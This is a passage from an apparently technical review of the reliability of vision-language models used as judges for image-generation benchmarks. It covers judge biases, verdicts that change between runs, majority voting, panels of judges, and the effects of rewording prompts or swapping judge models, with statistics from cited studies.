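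The five newer judges did the opposite, all giving lower ratings when Huang and colleagues added a word from the instruction to an edited image. Ratings for following the instruction fell by between 0.17 and 0.67 points. The difference may come more from the task than from the judges being newer. An editing judge compares the edited image with the original to check that nothing else has changed, so extra text counts as an unrequested change. A puzzle judge that sees the empty puzzle may behave more like the editing judges, but its designers can't assume that added text will always count against the generator.

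These shifts can be large enough to change a ranking. Huang and colleagues added the text to the images of one editing model at a time, leaving the other models' images unchanged. On a benchmark with 17 editing models, the affected model moved by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 places, depending on the judge, and the model in first place could change under each of the five judges. On another benchmark, with eight models, the average shift was less than one place and the leader never changed. An irrelevant feature therefore distorts a ranking most when only one generator's images have it and the generators' scores are close.

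Telling the judge to ignore all text would work for mazes but not for molecules or counting puzzles, where a label or a number may be the answer, so the criterion has to specify which text counts. In a counting puzzle, for example, the judge should compare the number written in the answer space and ignore a title that says the puzzle is solved.

### Preference for informative answers

Zou and colleagues suggest that removing the image made so little difference because their judges tended to choose the answer that offered more information. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the other made up a name and claimed that it was written on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

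To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared how often a judge agreed with people in two groups of pairs:

$$\text{informativeness bias} = \text{accuracy when people chose the more informative answer} - \text{accuracy when they chose the less informative one}.$$

On one benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 percentage points higher when people preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the difference was 40.6 points. People preferred the less informative answer in 32 percent of the pairs. This share and GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5 percent imply that it was right about 85 percent of the time when the more informative answer was better and about 26 percent of the time when it was worse. If the two kinds of pair had been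 equally common, its accuracy would have been about 56 percent, barely above guessing.

Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explains only part of the bias. When the researchers made the answers equally long, the bias fell to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

These results come from pairs of written answers, and the grading instructions asked for helpfulness and detail as well as accuracy. A yes/no judge that checks one route has much less reason to reward extra information. The closest equivalent in an image would be a diagram with many confident labels, some of them wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a caption describing the requested edit raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', so there is no sign yet that judges generally prefer images with explanatory text.

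Zou and colleagues developed a method called BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects the candidate answers against the image, then compares the originals with the corrected version. This lowered the bias by up to 17 percent and improved accuracy by up to 9.8 percent. A reference image serves the same purpose as the corrected version, but people have checked it. That should make the puzzle judge less prone to this bias, as long as it compares the two images.

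### Preference for the judge's own family

Companies often make both VLMs and image generators, so a judge may grade images from its own maker's generators and could pass them more readily than others. Santelmo and colleagues, who used Google's Gemini-3-Flash as their judge, found no substantial evidence of this bias. On image tasks, the judge passed 1 of the 15 wrong images from Google's generators (6.7 percent), a lower rate than the 3 of 20 it passed from other generators (15 percent).

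These counts are too small to settle the question. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 1 to 30 percent for Google's images and from 5 to 36 percent for the others. Two more false passes on Google's images would have given them the higher rate. If the true rates were 6.7 and 15 percent, researchers would need about 220 wrong images from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

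Other benchmarks give only limited evidence on whether judges favor image generators from their own developer. Chen and colleagues also used Gemini-3-Flash as a judge, but people checked its verdicts only on images from Nano Banana Pro, another Google model, so the check offers no comparison with other developers' models. On the exam drawings, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored Nano Banana Pro far above OpenAI's own GPT-Image-1.5, which makes a very strong preference for its own family unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

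There is much more evidence on captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs caption 4,500 photographs and score all the captions, including their own, which produced nearly 1.3 million scores. A model may rate its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers had to separate preference from quality. They adjusted for how generous each judge was and how widely its scores varied, then compared the scores that all 12 judges gave to the same model's captions. A positive result means that a model rated its own captions higher than expected from the other judges' scores.

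All 12 models favoured their own captions, whether or not they received human-written captions as references. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, at 3.02 standard deviations; the maximum possible with 12 judges is a little over 3. It therefore rated its own captions much more favourably than the other models did, but the score doesn't measure how many points the captions gained. Some related models also favoured one another's captions, perhaps because they shared components or training data.

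It's unclear whether judges' preference for their own output extends to images. Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model gives high scores to text to which it assigns high probability, and it assigns the highest probability to its own captions. A VLM usually didn't generate the image it judges, so this mechanism may be weaker or absent. The judge and the generator could still share training data or image components, so the preference should be tested for, not assumed. The test should compare false-pass and false-fail rates on human-graded images, because a higher pass rate for the judge's own family could simply mean that family makes better images.

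### Remedies and their limits

Swapping the order of the images reveals unstable verdicts but doesn't correct them. In their pairwise test, Huang and colleagues kept a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. For GPT-5.5, this reduced the share of pairs with a decision from 93 to 81 percent and raised accuracy on those pairs from 84.5 to 89.0 percent. For Qwen3.5-Plus, only 31 percent of pairs still had a decision, and accuracy fell from 49.9 to 36.7 percent, so most of its consistent choices were wrong. With a yes/no judge, the equivalent check is to ask in both orders and have a person grade the images on which the verdicts differ.

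Blank-image controls show whether the judge uses each image. The simplest one repeats the earlier wrong-reference test on candidates that the judge passed, first with a black reference and then with the reference from another maze. If 20 of 100 candidates still pass, the reference made no difference to those 20 verdicts. A black candidate should fail every time. The program that runs the benchmark should check for blank or missing files directly, without relying on the judge.

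Letting a judge decline to answer helps little when only the image is missing or wrong. When Lee, Park and Im gave GPT-5 mini the option of replying "N/A", it did so for 87 percent of the items with neither an image nor a question, but for only 9 percent when just the image was blacked out and 4 percent when the image was unrelated. Instructing the model to inspect the question, image and answer one by one worked better, raising its BD from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated ones. These scores are still low, and the model also became slightly less stable under harmless changes.

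Warning a judge about superficial features does little to reduce their effect. Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard changes that didn't affect how well an image matched its prompt. The effect of text repeating the request fell only from 5.8 to 5.3 percent, and it was 6.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution against same-family preference, but a benchmark that tests generators from every large company has no neutral judge. Combining judges can help. Koyama and colleagues found that a weighted combination of VLMs favored particular models less and still matched human ratings well. But a panel can only cancel biases that differ in direction from judge to judge. When Huang and colleagues took the median of five judges, the effects of model names and captions, which had varied between judges, almost disappeared. The effects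 of stickers, added text and claims about other reviewers remained because all five judges shared them.

Training on altered images could deal with shared biases more directly. The training set would need some pairs of images that differ in an irrelevant way and should get the same verdict, and others that differ in one small but decisive way and should get opposite verdicts. A judge trained only on the first kind may learn to overlook small errors. If the set has too many of the second kind, the judge may start to reject images over harmless differences, which *REFVNLI* gives as one explanation for its trained judge's poor results on landmarks.

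General training as a judge is no substitute. Lee, Park and Im tested two sizes of LLaVA-Critic, a VLM trained to evaluate answers. The 72-billion-parameter version was more stable under harmless changes than the 7-billion-parameter one, but its BD was lower for black images (0.147 against 0.238) and unrelated images (0.250 against 0.452). Anyone who trains a judge to ignore irrelevant changes should therefore rerun the blank-image controls afterwards and include kinds of alteration that were not in the training set.

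## Verdicts that change between runs, prompts and judge models

A judge may pass an image of a maze solution, then reject the same image a month later. If the request and the model were the same both times, the change came from chance in how the model writes its reply. Otherwise, an edit to the prompt may be responsible, or the company that runs the model may have replaced it with a newer version. Repeating an identical request measures only the effect of chance, so researchers have to test the effects of the wording and the model separately.

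### Why the same request can get different answers

A VLM usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge answers yes with a probability of 0.6. It will then fail the same image in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5 the probability of yes rises to 0.69, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. A judge that reasons first makes hundreds of these random choices before its verdict, and one different word early on can change how it describes the route.

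Hosted models often give different replies to the same input even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Hosting companies process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

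*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often verdicts changed between runs when two small OpenAI models chose the better of two written answers. For each of 29 questions, the models compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict.

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
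|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Yagubyan suggests that rounding and batching probably caused the remaining flips, but didn't test this. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some flips may come from a preference for one position. On one question the flip rate at temperature 0 was 50 percent, about the rate expected from a perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first answer.

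Norman and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a study of text judges, which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. They ran 17 of the models three to five times on the same items at temperature 0, with caching off so that no reply was a saved copy of an earlier one. On a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability and 0 is chance, the models averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. No model reached 1 on either test. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so a judge that writes a long analysis may vary more.

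### How often an image judge's verdicts split

Over three runs on yes/no checks, the image judge used by Han and colleagues had a variance of 0.029 with a reference and 0.034 without one. With answers scored as 1 or 0, the variance is zero if all three runs agree. If one run disagrees with the other two, the squared differences from the mean add up to 2/3. The variance is then 2/9 if that sum is divided by three, the number of runs, or 1/3 if it is divided by two, as statisticians often do for small samples.

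Han and colleagues describe the measure only as variance across three runs. If they averaged the variance of the individual checks, dividing the published figure by 2/9 (for population variance) or 1/3 (for sample variance) gives the share of checks whose verdicts differed between runs.

| | Variance | Checks with a 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a reference | 0.034 | 10–15% |
| Judge with a reference | 0.029 | 9–13% |
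| Three human experts | 0.011 | 3–5% |

Adding the reference removed about 15 percent of the splits, so the judge became only slightly more stable. These figures are per check, and each image had about four checks. If splits are independent across checks, 31 to 43 percent of images have at least one split check even with a reference. The share is lower if splits cluster on the same images.

Han and colleagues conclude that the judge's consistency is "competitive with human consensus". The judge did vary less than the experts on intermediate steps, but its variance on final images was more than twice theirs. The human figure also measures disagreement between three people, who may interpret a criterion differently, while the judge's figure measures disagreement between three runs of one model. A fair comparison would have one expert grade the same images again some weeks later, or compare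 three experts with three different judge models.

Random flips affect a benchmark's total less than its individual verdicts, because changes to yes and changes to no partly cancel. If a judge as unstable as this one graded 280 puzzles with one verdict each, the score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. Two equally good generators could end up three points apart through run noise alone. *MultiBanana* (2025), a benchmark for generating images from several references, ran its judge with three random seeds and reports a standard error below 0.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, with no clear increase as reference images were added. Many individual grades can still change between runs when the overall score is this stable.

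Split verdicts also tend to be concentrated in a minority of items. In Yagubyan's test at temperature 1, the average flip rate was about 14 percent, but the median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. About a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20 percent. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the overall rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs. In a maze test, a clear solution or a blank maze would probably get the same verdict on every run, but a faint line or a route that barely touches a wall might not.

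### Voting over repeated runs

An obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If a judge gives the wrong answer with probability $q$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

The effect depends on whether the judge is usually right about the image.

| Chance that one run is wrong | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
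|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.97% |

Voting corrects occasional slips, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when the judge misreads an image most of the time. For example, asking eleven times won't help if a gap in a maze wall is too small for the judge to notice.

Hu, Bell and Zheng took the majority answer from three runs on each of their easy questions. This raised agreement with people only from 94.7 to 95.3 percent, or by about one question in 131. If every question had an independent 5.3 percent chance of error on each run, the majority would have agreed with people on 99.2 percent. Nearly all the disagreements remained, so the judge probably made the same mistakes each time, although people may have been wrong on a few of the questions.

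The result is rough because there were so few errors, but it suggests that tripling the number of requests is a poor way to improve accuracy. Marking the evidence on the image helped the same judge far more on hard questions.

Running the judge repeatedly on the same image is useful for finding doubtful cases that a single run can miss. For example, a person can calculate the share of yes answers over ten runs and then grade the images with mixed verdicts. But this check misses every image that the judge consistently gets wrong.

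Many runs may be necessary to settle a doubtful verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90 percent and eleven to 95 percent, but on the less stable questions even 50 runs weren't enough to reach 95 percent. The majority of 50 runs is only the judge's most common answer, and people may disagree with it, so Yagubyan goes too far in calling runs that differ from it incorrect.

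### Panels of different judges

Different models might make different mistakes, so a panel of models could correct errors that repeated runs of one model can't. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer.

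To measure how much the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli recorded each judge as right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Here $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6.

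The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time as a panel if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. On two similar tests, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, but finding the best judge requires human labels.

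Part of the overlap could come from the items, since people often disagree about such sentences and a judge that differs from a narrow majority of 100 people hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies didn't reduce the overlap much. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. Step-by-step reasoning increased the correlation.

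An experiment with images in *Whose Values Are Generated?* supports this. Three VLMs compared the strength of values in the images and agreed with one another on 74 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.55. Their majority vote had a kappa of only 0.15 with people's judgments, half the best judge's, because the two weaker judges (0.12 to 0.14) usually outvoted the best one. The experiment was small and the comparisons were subjective, so the effect may be smaller for mazes.

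A second judge is useful only if it fails on different images than the first. So a different kind of checker, such as the object detector that Bhatnagar paired with a VLM, probably adds more information than another VLM.

### Repeatable judges can still be wrong

High repeatability doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Norman and colleagues found two text judges with repeatability above 0.95 and a strong preference for answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of all the judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it chose the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from 50%. On JudgeBench, its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988, and its rate of choosing the first answer was 12.5 points away from 50%.

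The researchers call this a paradox, but a judge that always chooses the first answer gives the same verdicts every time. Most of the repeatable judges in the study had much less position bias, so repeatability and position bias don't have to occur together. The researchers also warn against applying their findings to image judges without further tests.

A yes/no image judge could likewise be perfectly repeatable by failing every maze. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) proposes a test that would expose this, designed for VLMs that decide whether a simulated agent completed a task. The verdict must stay the same when only the presentation changes, but must change when a small edit turns success into failure. For a maze, researchers could reword the prompt, which should not change the verdict, and then redraw part of a correct path so that it crosses a wall, which should change the verdict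 from yes to no.

### Rewording the prompt

Small changes in wording can affect individual verdicts. Yagubyan gave each of the two OpenAI judges ten questions under two prompts that were meant to be equivalent, and ran each combination 20 times. The majority verdict changed between prompts for 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. However, the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording. The verdicts on some questions were also so evenly split that the majority could have changed by chance.

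Kohli found that a panel's overall score can stay steady when the prompt changes. The nine judges together scored 72.0 percent with the original prompt, 72.5 percent with a reworded one and 72.9 percent with the possible answers in reverse order. These scores don't show how many individual answers changed, because new mistakes could have replaced old ones.

*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) describes a control that could help with image judges. The study gave thirteen VLMs text to label, sometimes with an irrelevant image and an instruction to ignore it, and counted how often the image changed the label. The control kept the image fixed and deleted only the paragraph with that instruction, which showed how far a change to the prompt alone could move a label. The models also took the most likely token each time, which reduces random variation.

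A puzzle benchmark could word the same criterion in several ways and, as in a test for bias, account for how often verdicts change when the original prompt is repeated. Prompts that change the criterion need separate treatment because some verdicts should change with them. For example, replacing "the route must match the reference" with "the route must reach the exit without crossing a wall" should change the verdict on a valid alternative route from no to yes.

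### Replacing the judge

Hu, Bell and Zheng had three VLMs answer the same 365 questions about generated images. Gemini 2.5 Flash, their usual judge, matched GPT-5.6 on 96.7 percent of the results and GPT-4.1 on the same share. The two OpenAI models matched each other on 97.6 percent. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a judge that compares two mazes and answers with one word. In this benchmark, the VLMs reported simple facts, many hard questions had the evidence marked on the image, and the same program calculated the final answers for all three models.

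The figures also suggest that the judges share some errors. Gemini differed from people on 17 questions but from GPT-5.6 on only 12, so GPT-5.6 must have given the same answer as Gemini on at least 5 of the 17. If the two models' errors were independent and equally common, they would share only about one on average.

However, judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. On the checklist questions in *MDMR-Bench*, Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-1.8 each agreed with people about 85 percent of the time. If two of these judges never made mistakes on the same questions, they would agree with each other about 70 percent of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people 80 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.472 compared with 0.642 for Gemini. Replacing Gemini with Qwen would therefore probably change more verdicts than replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Doubao-1.8.

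Changing the judge can also change a ranking. When Liu and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with Qwen3.5-27B, the rank correlation between the two orderings of nine generators was 0.833. If there were no ties, 3 of the 36 pairs of generators switched order. The two judges matched human scores about equally well, but only Gemini's ranking of all nine generators was the same as the human ranking.

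Judges can differ most in how readily they say yes. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had several VLMs judge whether images looked realistic. Of these, Gemini accepted the largest share of real images (99.4 percent) and the smallest share of artificially altered ones (43.8 percent). Kappa between judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which judge was right. It recommends using the scores to rank methods, not as absolute measures.

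Switching to a newer version of the same model can also have a large effect on verdicts. In Norman and colleagues' study, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it rose only from 0.451 to 0.457. A developer who compared the versions only on MT-Bench could conclude that upgrading would change few verdicts, when it would change many on questions with a correct answer.

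Even switching to a more accurate judge makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose a generator solves 25 percent of a set of puzzles. A judge with false-pass and false-fail rates of 10 percent gives it a score of 30 percent. A better judge, with a false-pass rate of 2 percent and a false-fail rate of 5 percent, gives it about 25 percent. The score falls although the generator hasn't changed. Benchmark designers should keep the candidate images and regrade them all whenever they change the judge.

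Anyone who replaces a judge should retest the safeguards built around the old one. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had VLMs choose the best of several generated images for 300 prompts about different cultures, then choose again with the images in a different order. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, keeping only the choices that stayed the same removed many bad ones. An 8-billion-parameter judge had almost no position bias, and the same filter mostly discarded good choices.

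Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure it, since their runs took only five weeks. A benchmark's designers can detect such updates by having the model regrade a fixed set of human-graded images every few months. If repeated runs normally change 6 percent of the verdicts and the latest run changes 20 percent, the model has probably changed. Designers can avoid the problem by using an open model and saving its weights and the software that runs it.

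### What to report

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching off, and a check for position bias whenever repeatability is above 0.95. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs, which would be expensive for a large image benchmark and would do little about errors that repeat from run to run. A cheaper plan is to grade every image once and a random sample several times, then spend the savings on human grading.

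Whatever the number of runs, readers need the judge's exact version, the grading dates, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the full prompt. They also need to know how the researchers combined the runs and how often the verdicts split. An invented report on a test of 280 puzzles might read, "Three runs at temperature 0, majority verdict, 14 split verdicts (5 percent), scores of 24.6, 25.0 and 25.7 percent in the individual runs." If the judge answers a checklist, the split rate should cover whole images as well as single questions, since one changed answer can reverse a strict verdict. Researchers should also report the rate separately for each generator, because a judge may be less consistent when a generator draws faint lines than when it draws clear ones.
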